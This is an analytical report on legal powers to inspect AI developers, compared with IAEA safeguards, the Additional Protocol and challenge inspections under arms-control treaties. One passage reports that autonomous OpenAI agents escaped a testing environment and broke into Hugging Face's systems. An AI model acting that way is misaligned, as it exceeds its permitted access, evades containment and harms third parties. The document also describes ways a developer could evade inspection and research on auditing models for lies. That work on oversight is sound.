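# Legal Powers to Inspect AI Developers' Facilities

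## What an inspection power is and who holds one

An inspection power is a legal right to enter a place or a computer system and examine it, with legal consequences for anyone who refuses. Governments have long used such powers to send labour inspectors into factories and food inspectors into kitchens, whether or not the owner consents. Internationally, the best-known holder of such a power is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check declared nuclear material in countries that have signed a treaty allowing this, called a safeguards agreement.

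AI developers are newer targets of inspection. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and keep most of their code, training records and internal test results private. The law already gives these companies some duties, such as assessing the risks of their most powerful models. Whether those duties are good is a separate question from whether the law can add a right of inspection to them, and how far that right could reach.

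The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The brief gives the views of independent scientists, not of the United Nations. The scientists think that outsiders could check, now or soon, how much computing power a developer uses and where, what data went into training, and whether the developer followed its safety-testing procedures. They add that self-reporting, on which current rules partly rely, does not replace external oversight. The verifier, the party that does the checking, may be an international body, a foreign state, a domestic regulator or an expert appointed by one of these.

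### The five elements

Two laws that both grant "a right to inspect" can grant very different powers. The power depends on who may enter, which place or system they may enter, what triggers the inspection, what they may examine, and what happens if they are refused.

The party under inspection cares a great deal about who the verifier is. A company that would open its code to a domestic regulator may fear theft if the inspectors work for a rival government. An expert has no special right to enter unless an authority has appointed them.

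Defining the place to inspect is harder for AI than for a chemical plant. A developer may write code in one city and train the model on a cloud company's chips in another country. A power to inspect the developer's "premises" would not cover those chips. The UN board's scientists note that developers can also rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get around checks that depend on where the hardware is.

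*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes three arrangements for the timing of inspections. Inspectors may come periodically, stay on site at all times, or come at short notice because someone suspects a violation, as in a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. The arrangement largely determines how much time a site has to hide things.

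The scope of an inspection power can be very narrow. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an inspector might see enough to confirm that no unauthorised training run is under way, but not enough to learn what the chips are working on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an even narrower power, limited to visits to the largest clusters of chips, where inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. Such a narrow power protects trade secrets well, but it is useful only if the monitoring equipment exists.

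A party that has broken the rules can refuse to let inspectors in, so an inspection may never uncover the violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, mentions two legal responses. The law can presume that a refusal indicates a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or it can treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The presumption works only if someone is willing to draw the inference and act on it. Under the second approach the refusal is enough, and nobody has to prove what the party was hiding. In domestic law the consequence might be a fine, a court order or the loss of a licence, though a fine deters little if the company values its secret more.

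Outside researchers can be let into a developer's offices without holding an inspection power. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The investigation had visitors, a place, a trigger and a scope, but the account gives no indication that OpenAI would have faced a legal penalty for turning the researchers away, so they held no inspection power under the definition used here.

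### Asking, testing and entering

Verifiers can get at a developer in three ways: they can demand information, test a model remotely, or enter premises.

A demand for information is the inspection power that takes the least effort to use. The verifier writes to the company, which must produce documents, logs or answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, for example, that under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, a formal request to the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform many distinct tasks) must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The weakness of this power is that the verifier can compare documents with one another but not with what they describe.

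Remote testing makes a verifier less dependent on the developer's answers, because the verifier can question the model directly. The value of such testing depends on the level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sees only the model's outputs, from white-box access, which includes its architecture, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Gray-box access lies between them. "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, training data and internal evaluation results, so it overlaps with a demand for information. Most outside testers get black-box access, at the developer's discretion. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), black-box access with little accompanying information and little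 time supports only basic assurance and is suitable for minor updates or for models of low systemic risk.

More depth is not always better, though. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with small neural networks and varied how far each could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had:

- When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups, queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to internals.
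- When the task was to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access to internals was decisive.
- When the task was to spot lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer was crucial, while additional queries and computing capacity helped modestly.

The first two experiments used small classifiers built for the purpose, so legislators cannot take a threshold from the results. The results do suggest that a right to query a model from outside is least adequate when the verifier suspects the company of doctoring the evidence, which is also when compulsion matters most.

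Entering a facility lets a verifier examine the hardware, inspect code on the developer's own machines and talk to an engineer, none of which is possible through queries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection of data centres can often stand in for technical checks that are not yet feasible. Entry also helps with a problem central to Baker and colleagues' framework, which is that a verifier has to confirm both that the declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Answers and remote tests mostly concern what the company has declared. A visit can show whether a known data centre holds more than its declaration covers, but finding a data centre that nobody knows about depends on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and satellites.

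What a visit reveals depends on the site. The usual starting point is a 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues, who list ten verification methods and sort them by whose cooperation each needs. Five are national technical means, such as satellite imagery or customs data, which a state can use alone. Two depend on special features in AI chips. The remaining three are inspections, which require access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The distinction between asking, testing and entering is a separate one, based on what the verifier does rather than who must agree to it.

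| Site | Demand for information | Remote test of a model | Entry (after Wasil and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's office | Safety documents, internal test results, training records | The model's behaviour and, with deeper access, its internals | Code in use, whether evaluations and safeguards run as described, staff concerns about safety and security |
| Data centre | Declared chip inventory, power use, customers | That a model responds, but not what else runs on the same chips | Chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power, signs of tampering |
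| Chip factory | Production and sales records | Next to nothing, since the product is hardware | Type and number of machines, floor area, samples of unfinished chips |

For the data-centre row, Wasil and colleagues think a visit will probably detect an unauthorised training run only if the chips keep activity logs. Without logs, an inspector can count the hardware but cannot tell what it computed before the visit. An operator might also falsify the logs.

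Chip factories are easier to assess. Very few firms can make advanced chips, and the latest generation requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. An inspector who finds these machines knows roughly what the factory can make, and the number of machines sets an upper bound on its output. That bound also limits how many chips could be in undeclared data centres.

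The evidence at a developer's office is mostly software and people, and both are easy to move. Wasil and colleagues list several evasions, including finishing the work in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. An inspector's skill does not help against this evasion, because the gap is in the second element, the legal definition of the place.

### Treaties bind states, statutes bind companies

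An inspection right can exist in international law or in national law. The basic rule of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is that a treaty binds the states that join it. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Companies are not parties to such treaties, so if a future AI treaty promised international inspectors access to a data centre, the promise would come from the state where the data centre is located (the host state).

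A company's duty to admit inspectors under a treaty would normally come from implementing legislation, the domestic law that makes the treaty's inspection duties binding on companies. In some legal systems, courts can apply a sufficiently precise treaty rule directly, but even there, penalties for refusal, search procedures and protection for trade secrets usually need a statute.

An inspection power can exist under a treaty but not in national law, or the reverse. If a state ratifies a treaty but never legislates, a company that turns inspectors away has broken no law that applies to it. The state may still be in breach of the treaty, and it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. A national regulator may also hold strong powers under a statute with no treaty behind it, in which case other governments learn only what that regulator is able and willing to share. The five elements therefore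 have to be established separately at each level. This matters most for the last element, the consequence of refusal, which falls on the state under the treaty and on the company under the statute. Wasil and colleagues note another weakness of treaty inspections, that they may need the permission of the state under suspicion.

Existing duties often come without any right of inspection. A supplementary authority is a later legal instrument that adds access rights to an obligation already in force. It might be a protocol between states, such as the Additional Protocol that widens the IAEA's access, or a new statute within one state. These instruments can take a long time to establish. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates only from the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency's founding.

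A quicker route is to argue that the existing treaty already contains the right, so no state has to ratify anything new. Treaty law gives some room for this, because the parties' later agreements and consistent practice count in interpreting their treaty. But the text must support that reading, and a duty to "cooperate" or to "provide information" does not obviously include a duty to let outside inspectors into a server hall. A protocol is much clearer, but unless the treaty provides otherwise, it binds only the states that accept it. A domestic statute has an advantage here, because it can bind a company without the company's agreement.

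Consent is a third basis for inspection. A company may invite evaluators in, and several developers have pledged to do so, but the company chooses the terms and can usually withdraw them. The three bases differ in what happens when the inspected party changes its mind. If it had only consented, the visit ends. If the verifier relies on a new reading of an old text, the two sides will dispute what that text means. If a supplementary authority binds the party, refusing is itself a breach.

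### The Commission's talks of May 2026

In the spring of 2026, the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Those duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers would begin only on 2 August 2026. Between those dates, two American companies developed models with advanced hacking abilities, and the Commission wanted access to them.

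OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic, whose model Mythos had set off the debate, but had nothing comparable to report. CNA's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 May, "We're not at a stage where we can speculate on potential access." The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Regnier avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos. The Commission had not decided whether OpenAI's model would go to its AI Office, which enforces the Act against these providers, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA or another department. Anthropic had given Mythos to partners it chose, and Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public body that had tested it directly.

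Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that by the end of the month Commission officials were planning to visit San Francisco to ask for access. The companies controlled nearly all of the five elements, including which model could be accessed, when, and by whom. Refusing would have lost them some goodwill. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to August as the remedy. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes her as saying that information requests and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" then.

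ENISA got a later version, Mythos 5, in September, about three months after its release to approved partners. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun by then, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The company's willingness was not the only obstacle. The months of waiting followed export control orders from the United States government, which a European power to compel Anthropic would not, by itself, have lifted. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported the orders in October, and an EU official conceded that the same thing could happen again.

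## Adding inspection rights to an existing treaty: the nuclear Additional Protocol

The best-known supplementary authority is the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The agency's Board of Governors approved the protocol's standard text in 1997, when some of the safeguards agreements it was meant to strengthen were about twenty-five years old. The process took six years, and the agency first had to work out how much of the access it wanted was already allowed under those agreements.

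### What inspectors could do before 1991

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. These agreements follow a model document, INFCIRC/153.

Under such an agreement, the state first reports its nuclear material and describes its facilities. Inspectors make ad hoc visits to check that report, then make routine inspections to compare the operator's records with the material on site. The agreement limits the number and intensity of routine inspections and restricts them to agreed "strategic points" in each facility. Special inspections can go further, but the agency has seldom tried to use them.

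Paragraph 2 of this text gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" the relevant material, and nothing in the text limits the IAEA to what a state has declared. The drafters rejected one government's proposal to limit inspection to material that the state had reported. For two decades, though, the IAEA checked declared plants for undeclared production but did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

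After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, where inspectors had regularly checked declared fuel in other buildings.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* attributes the failure to the safeguards rules, which it says allowed inspection only of declared facilities and only of certain areas within them. That is true of routine inspections but not of the agreement as a whole, which gave the IAEA a wider mandate than it had used. The agency could use more of that mandate by changing its own habits, but it also had too few practical means of carrying it out, and fixing that required more from the states.

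### Programme 93+2: what needed new consent

At the end of 1993 the IAEA launched a reform plan called Programme 93+2, which was supposed to take two years. The agency's staff, the Secretariat, had to decide which reforms the existing agreements already permitted. In February 1995 they gave the Board two ways of reading those agreements. The generous reading was that the agency was obliged to verify that no undeclared material existed, so the agreements had to give it whatever it needed to do so. The restrictive reading was that this obligation did not itself grant any powers, so each measure needed explicit authority.

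Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, reconstruct the debate from the Board's records. Egypt wanted the restrictive reading. Spain defended the generous one, citing the Vienna Convention's rule that a treaty's object and purpose guide its interpretation. It suggested that the Board or the agency's General Conference could declare what the agreements meant. The Secretariat had the most to gain from Spain's approach, but it advised caution. It replied that each safeguards agreement is a contract between the agency and a state, so the agency could not settle the meaning alone. The Secretariat also did not want to depend on voluntary permission, which a state could withdraw.

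In May 1995 the Secretariat divided the reforms in two. Part 1 contained measures that it could carry out under existing authority, and Part 2 those that needed new authority. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* gives three examples from Part 1: environmental sampling, the use of satellite imagery and the early provision of design information. It is fairly easy to see why these fitted the old agreements:

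- Inspectors who may already enter a plant can wipe its surfaces for traces of undeclared enrichment while they are there.
- Satellite images require no entry at all.
- States already owed the agency design information about new facilities, and the agreements left the deadline to technical annexes.

Under Part 1, the agency's analysts also began to assess a state's nuclear programme as a whole instead of assessing each facility separately.

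Part 2 covered information about, and access to, every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste. The text of the existing comprehensive agreements was an obstacle to this because they apply to specified forms of nuclear material, and INFCIRC/153 expressly excludes material in mining and ore processing. A workshop that makes centrifuge parts may hold no nuclear material at all, so it is hard to derive a right to enter it from a duty to safeguard nuclear material, even if that duty is read generously.

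The line between the two parts was also politically convenient. Rosenthal and colleagues find that governments debated the need for new authority surprisingly little. Most either wanted explicit new powers or were willing to assume that they were necessary, which avoided a long and possibly inconclusive dispute over individual measures. The United States openly counted this as an advantage. Germany was less convinced, arguing in December 1995 that existing rights, above all special inspections, were enough for the hard cases and that the system needed a new "safeguards culture".

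Creating a separate protocol had a drawback, because a state that has not accepted it can cite it as proof that the older agreement does not go as far. Rosenthal and colleagues think this inference holds politically, if not also legally. The counter-argument is that INFCIRC/153 itself creates the duty to verify that declarations are complete, as the Board confirmed several times before anyone had drafted a protocol. On this view, the protocol gives the agency better means to carry out an existing duty. That seems right about the duty, but the agency's practice shows that the duty achieves little alone. As a matter of policy, the IAEA does not report that a state is free of undeclared nuclear material unless the state has a protocol in force.

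Regulators of AI companies could face the same difficulty. If a regulator asks for a new inspection statute, a company can cite the request as evidence that existing law gave the regulator no right to enter.

### What the 1997 protocol added

Committee 24, a committee of the Board, started work on the text in July 1996. The draft went through six complete versions, and the Board approved the final text without change on 15 May 1997. The approved text is known as the Model Additional Protocol, or INFCIRC/540.

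The protocol must be attached to a particular safeguards agreement. The agreement's provisions continue to apply unless they conflict with the protocol, in which case the protocol prevails. The Secretariat was originally willing to let each state choose the legal form, such as an exchange of letters. The European Union wanted identical, binding terms for all, and the states settled on a single instrument, partly to prevent diverging interpretations. A state with a comprehensive agreement that joins the protocol must accept all of it.

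Its first effect is on what states have to declare. They must describe:

- uranium mines
- every building on a nuclear site
- research on the fuel cycle, even where it involves no nuclear material
- the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment
- their plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years

Governments negotiating the Additional Protocol disagreed over whether they would have to pass laws covering many private activities that involved no nuclear material, and some had constitutional concerns about inspectors on private property. The committee settled on a weaker duty, under which the state makes "every reasonable effort" to supply certain information or access. AI development is mostly private, so an AI protocol that copied this wording would place only the weaker duty on states for most of the activity it needed to cover.

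The second effect is complementary access. Inspectors may visit any place on a nuclear site, and certain other locations such as mines, to check for undeclared nuclear material or activity. They need no evidence of wrongdoing, so a request does not amount to an accusation. They may visit other declared locations, such as an equipment factory, only to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. They may also visit a closed facility to confirm that it is out of use.

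The protocol's right to inspect undeclared sites is narrower than the snap inspections news reports often describe, though that description is roughly true. Under Article 5, the agency can name any location in the country for environmental sampling. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means. Sampling across a wide area requires the Board's approval and consultations with the state.

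The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. The minimum falls to two hours when inspectors want to see another place on a site where they are already conducting an inspection or checking a facility's design. In a case like Tuwaitha, the shorter period would leave little time to empty a building next door to the one being inspected. Inspectors can examine records, look around, take samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals, although the state may ask for managed access to protect sensitive items.

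Under Article 4, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the wider declarations. It must have a reason for each location it picks, whereas routine safeguards resemble an audit, in which inspectors return at intervals to check the same stock. The restriction keeps costs down and reassures states that the protocol will not become a second programme of routine inspections. It also leaves much of what states declare without any on-site check. The protocol still has a deterrent effect because states cannot predict which locations the agency will choose, but that effect depends on analysts choosing well.

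### Who has accepted it, and on what terms

In December 2021, 138 Additional Protocols were in force, according to a later update of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015). By the end of October 2024 there were 143, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Twelve more states had signed a protocol but not brought it into force. Eight states with significant nuclear activities, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, had not begun negotiations.

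Each of these states is free to refuse. During the drafting, Algeria got the foreword changed from describing a model for states "willing to" strengthen safeguards to describing one designed "in order to" strengthen them. Rosenthal and colleagues read this and a similar edit as hints of an obligation to join, but no government openly proposed one. Some states maintain that comprehensive safeguards are enough and that the protocol is an unnecessary burden. Egypt has refused to take on more until Israel joins the NPT or the region becomes a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Governments could bargain over an AI protocol in the same way, withholding consent because of a dispute unrelated to the facilities to be inspected.

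In October 1996, the nuclear-weapon states wanted the protocol's title to limit it to states with comprehensive safeguards, which the NPT does not require of them. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to carrying the whole burden, and acceptance by important ones such as Germany and Japan was linked to acceptance by the weapon states. All five weapon states made commitments at the Board meeting that approved the model protocol, and Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that it would have passed without those commitments. Each weapon state could choose which measures to accept, and Brazil complained about this.

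The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT accepted very different versions of the Additional Protocol. The United States took most of the model text, and its protocol came into force in January 2009. But it covers only civilian facilities and excludes activities with "direct national security significance". The United States decides what falls under that exclusion and when and where to apply managed access. According to the James Martin Center, the stated purpose of the US protocol is to help the IAEA develop better techniques for use in other countries. Britain and France have no such exclusion, but their protocols apply only to activities with links to non-nuclear-weapon states. Russia and China supply information about their dealings with those states and, by the Center's account, do not admit inspectors to any facility. India, which never joined the NPT, reports its nuclear-related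 exports and grants no complementary access.

These gaps are tolerable for nuclear safeguards because the NPT does not forbid the five weapon states to have weapons, so inspectors there have few possible violations to find. But a treaty limiting the development of powerful AI would depend most on verifying compliance by the United States and China, home to most leading developers. A government could also adapt the wording of the American exclusion to exempt any data centre that runs military or intelligence work, with little explanation.

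### Iran: access that depended on a bargain

Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the terms voluntarily until 2006. In January 2016 it began applying them again, provisionally, as part of the 2015 nuclear deal with major powers. The United States left that deal in 2018 and imposed heavy sanctions. In February 2021, on its parliament's instructions, Iran suspended the protocol a second time. Inspectors had wider access only while Iran thought the bargain worth keeping, a weakness of voluntary permission that the Secretariat had seen in 1995.

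Ratification would have made withdrawal legally harder, but it would not have settled Iran's separate dispute with the IAEA over a Part 1 measure, the early notification of new facilities. The original rule, Code 3.1 of the technical arrangements under a safeguards agreement, required design information at least 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. In 1992 the Board called for a modified version, under which a state notifies the agency as soon as it decides to build. Iran accepted the change in 2003, announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old rule, and stopped applying the modified version again in 2021. It has argued that its parliament never ratified the change. The IAEA responds that a state cannot drop an agreed arrangement on its own. Although the agency had treated early notification as within its existing authority, the dispute is still about consent.

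The dispute has practical consequences for a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran disclosed to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel's attacks began that day and the visit never took place. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency still has no plans of the plant and does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. Under the modified code, Iran would have had to provide design information when it decided to build, whereas the deadline under the old code depends on when nuclear material arrives, which the agency cannot establish without a visit.

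By late 2026 the breakdown extended well beyond the protocol. Israeli and American forces struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. In between, in November 2025, the Board demanded that Iran report on its uranium and bombed facilities "without delay". Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»* gives the vote as 19 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and 12 abstentions. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in twenty years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but did not get into any other facility.

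The IAEA's report of 13 November acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency nevertheless could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The most worrying item is a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The last estimate, from June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms, which the agency thinks would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

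Iran insists that it is still meeting its obligations. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that on 15 November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was permanently over. He suspected that the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Whatever his motives, an inspector's account of a bombed facility would help anyone planning to bomb it again, and Iran has reason to fear leaks.

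The missing protocol does not explain all of this. Iran declared the uranium and the main plants, so the comprehensive agreement already entitles inspectors to verify them, and Iran is refusing that access. A protocol would help the agency look for a hidden stock or an undeclared plant. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, was still able to tell the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities. The agency presumably relied on satellite images, a Part 1 measure that does not need Iran's permission.

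### Saudi Arabia: extra powers without the protocol

On 22 July 2026 Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a nuclear cooperation deal, known as a 123 agreement after the section of American law that governs such deals. It would let Saudi Arabia build American reactors and enrich uranium. The deal does not require an Additional Protocol. A separate bilateral safeguards agreement takes the protocol's place, and the IAEA would carry out the inspections.

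Under American law, a partner must normally have implemented an Additional Protocol before such a deal goes to Congress. The president can waive this requirement by reporting that the agreement serves national security and does not contribute to proliferation. Trump submitted such a report in November 2025.

At a press conference on 7 September, Grossi said the planned powers over enrichment, uranium conversion and reprocessing were "very, very similar" to those in a protocol. He did not elaborate, according to Murphy (2026) in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*. Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief* reports that the text, which was available to journalists by November, copies the protocol's notice periods but limits short-notice access to "covered" sites. Diplomats said the Board approved it on 18 November.

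| | Comprehensive agreement (routine inspections) | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors may go | Agreed strategic points in declared facilities | Any place on a nuclear site; mines and some other locations | Any place on a covered site |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours or one week, depending on the facility | 24 hours; two hours if already on the site | 24 hours; two hours if already on a covered site |
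| Undeclared locations | No | Yes, for environmental sampling | No |
| Who accepts it | NPT members without nuclear weapons | Each state that chooses to | Saudi Arabia and the United States |

The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) criticises the arrangement for reaching only sites where the two countries cooperate. The arrangement leaves out uranium mining and milling and some research, and inspectors could not use it to follow up evidence of illicit work at an undeclared site. Grossi told the Board in November that the IAEA would get access to "any sites" for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing in the kingdom. The two accounts can be reconciled because the text restricts Saudi activities such as enrichment to covered sites, so every lawful enrichment plant would be open to inspectors. A secret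 plant would break the agreement, but the agreement would not give anyone the right to search for it.

Whether the outcome is "very satisfactory", as Grossi called it, depends on the risk. The bilateral text is a strong safeguard against Saudi Arabia misusing a plant built with American technology, but it adds almost nothing to the comprehensive agreement's protection against a hidden programme like Iraq's. The protocol was created to address hidden programmes, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that the kingdom will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does, so I think the critics have the better argument. Reuters also notes that Grossi is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States to at least accept his candidacy.

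According to Gulf News' *UN watchdog welcomes safeguards in US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement*, Saudi Arabia has promised some further verification measures "on a voluntary basis". It could presumably withdraw them. As of 18 November, the deal was still before Congress. It will take effect unless Congress votes to object within 90 session days, and if the president vetoed the objection, Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. Trump has also made the deal conditional on Saudi recognition of Israel. The Arms Control Association expects other governments to ask for the same terms if the deal goes ahead.

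### When a second layer works

Before the Additional Protocol, NPT members had already made a broad commitment to place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, so a right to look for undeclared material helped the IAEA verify that commitment. Inspectors have much less to verify when the original duty is narrow. If a law requires an AI developer only to publish a safety policy, a later right of entry might show whether the company follows that policy, but it could not turn the policy into a limit on training. Drafters who expect to add inspections later should therefore write the original duty broadly, even if they cannot yet agree on how to check it.

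States also need a reason to accept the extra access. Some join the protocol to strengthen non-proliferation, others because a supplier requires it in return for nuclear technology. The Saudi deal shows that this pressure can quickly disappear when the supplier wants the contract more than the inspections. Countries that export advanced AI chips could have similar leverage, but they too might give up inspections to secure a sale.

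A uniform text makes selective acceptance harder. The protocol is strongest among states with comprehensive agreements, which must accept all of it, and weakest among states that could choose which parts to accept. An AI treaty would have to deny that choice to the leading AI states in particular, but they are the states best placed to insist on it. I see no legal technique that avoids this problem. A treaty could delay its entry into force until named states had accepted the full text, but that would also give each of them a veto.

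Ratification also matters, although Iran's conduct under its comprehensive agreement shows that even a binding treaty does not guarantee inspectors access. Inspecting private facilities also calls for implementing legislation, and a duty to make "every reasonable effort" may not force a government to pass any. The government could report that it asked the company and the company declined.

No treaty in force obliges states to declare their AI data centres or training runs, so an international protocol for AI would have to create that duty as well as the right to inspect.

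## Inspections on demand and states that refuse them

Suspicions often concern places that routine inspections do not cover or events between visits. Some treaties allow inspections on demand for such cases. These treaties differ mostly in who can start an inspection and who can stop it.

### Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies compliance. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) contains the main rules. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, and the accused state must let the inspectors in. An annex, *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* (same site), adds a detailed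 timetable.

| Step | What the convention requires |
|---|---|
| Request | The accusing state writes to the OPCW's Executive Council and its director-general, who confirms receipt within 1 hour |
| Chance to block | Within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all Council members can vote to stop the inspection, if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope |
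| Notice | The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before inspectors reach its point of entry |
| Exit monitoring | Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Perimeter | Inspectors reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival if the state has declared the facility, otherwise within 36 hours |
| Dispute over the perimeter | The two sides may negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours, after which the state's alternative, which must enclose the whole requested area, becomes final |
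| Access inside | The state must provide it within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country |
| Duration | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |

The Council has 41 members, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and a government that abstains or stays away in effect helps the inspection go ahead.

The twelve hours' notice applies only to the inspectors' arrival in the country. If the state uses every delay that the annex allows, five days can pass between learning the location and letting the inspectors in. At a chemical plant this may not matter much, because traces of chemicals are hard to remove and inspectors can take air, soil and waste-water samples at the perimeter while they wait. In that time, the operator of an AI data centre could delete its activity logs and send a model's weights to another country.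 The exit checks would not catch this, because they cover vehicles, not network traffic. They also exempt people leaving the site, so an engineer could walk out with a storage drive. An AI treaty that borrowed this timetable would also need a duty to preserve logs and restrict outgoing data from the moment of notice.

### A treaty that requires a vote first

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, any member may request an on-site inspection to find out whether a nuclear explosion has taken place, but the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it. The Council must decide within 96 hours of the request (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). In the meantime, the accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself.

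The accusing state must also base its request on data from the treaty's own network of monitoring stations, on technical information that a state has collected lawfully by its own means, or on both. A defector's testimony would not be enough. Once the Council approves, inspectors have 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more, which is far longer than the chemical weapons treaty allows. They must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to end it.

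If 20 Council members want an inspection, 10 oppose it and everyone else abstains, the inspection proceeds under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where blocking it takes 31 votes, but fails under the test-ban treaty, where approving it takes 30. A rule of "proceeds unless blocked" therefore matters most when many governments would rather not take sides, which is likely when the accused is a powerful state. The twelve-hour limit also leaves the accused little time to lobby.

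A state could abuse inspections on demand to harass a rival or look at its technology. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can examine whether an abusive accuser should bear some of the cost. The test-ban treaty's Executive Council can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council, even though its vote on each request already filters out weak ones. An AI treaty that adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention's easier trigger would have more need of the test-ban treaty's heavier penalties.

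No one has tried the test-ban procedure, because the treaty is not in force. All 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

### Why no state has demanded one

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection procedure is in force, but Galvis (2025), in *For the Sake of All Mankind*, found that it "has never been put to use". No request for such an inspection had become public by late November 2026.

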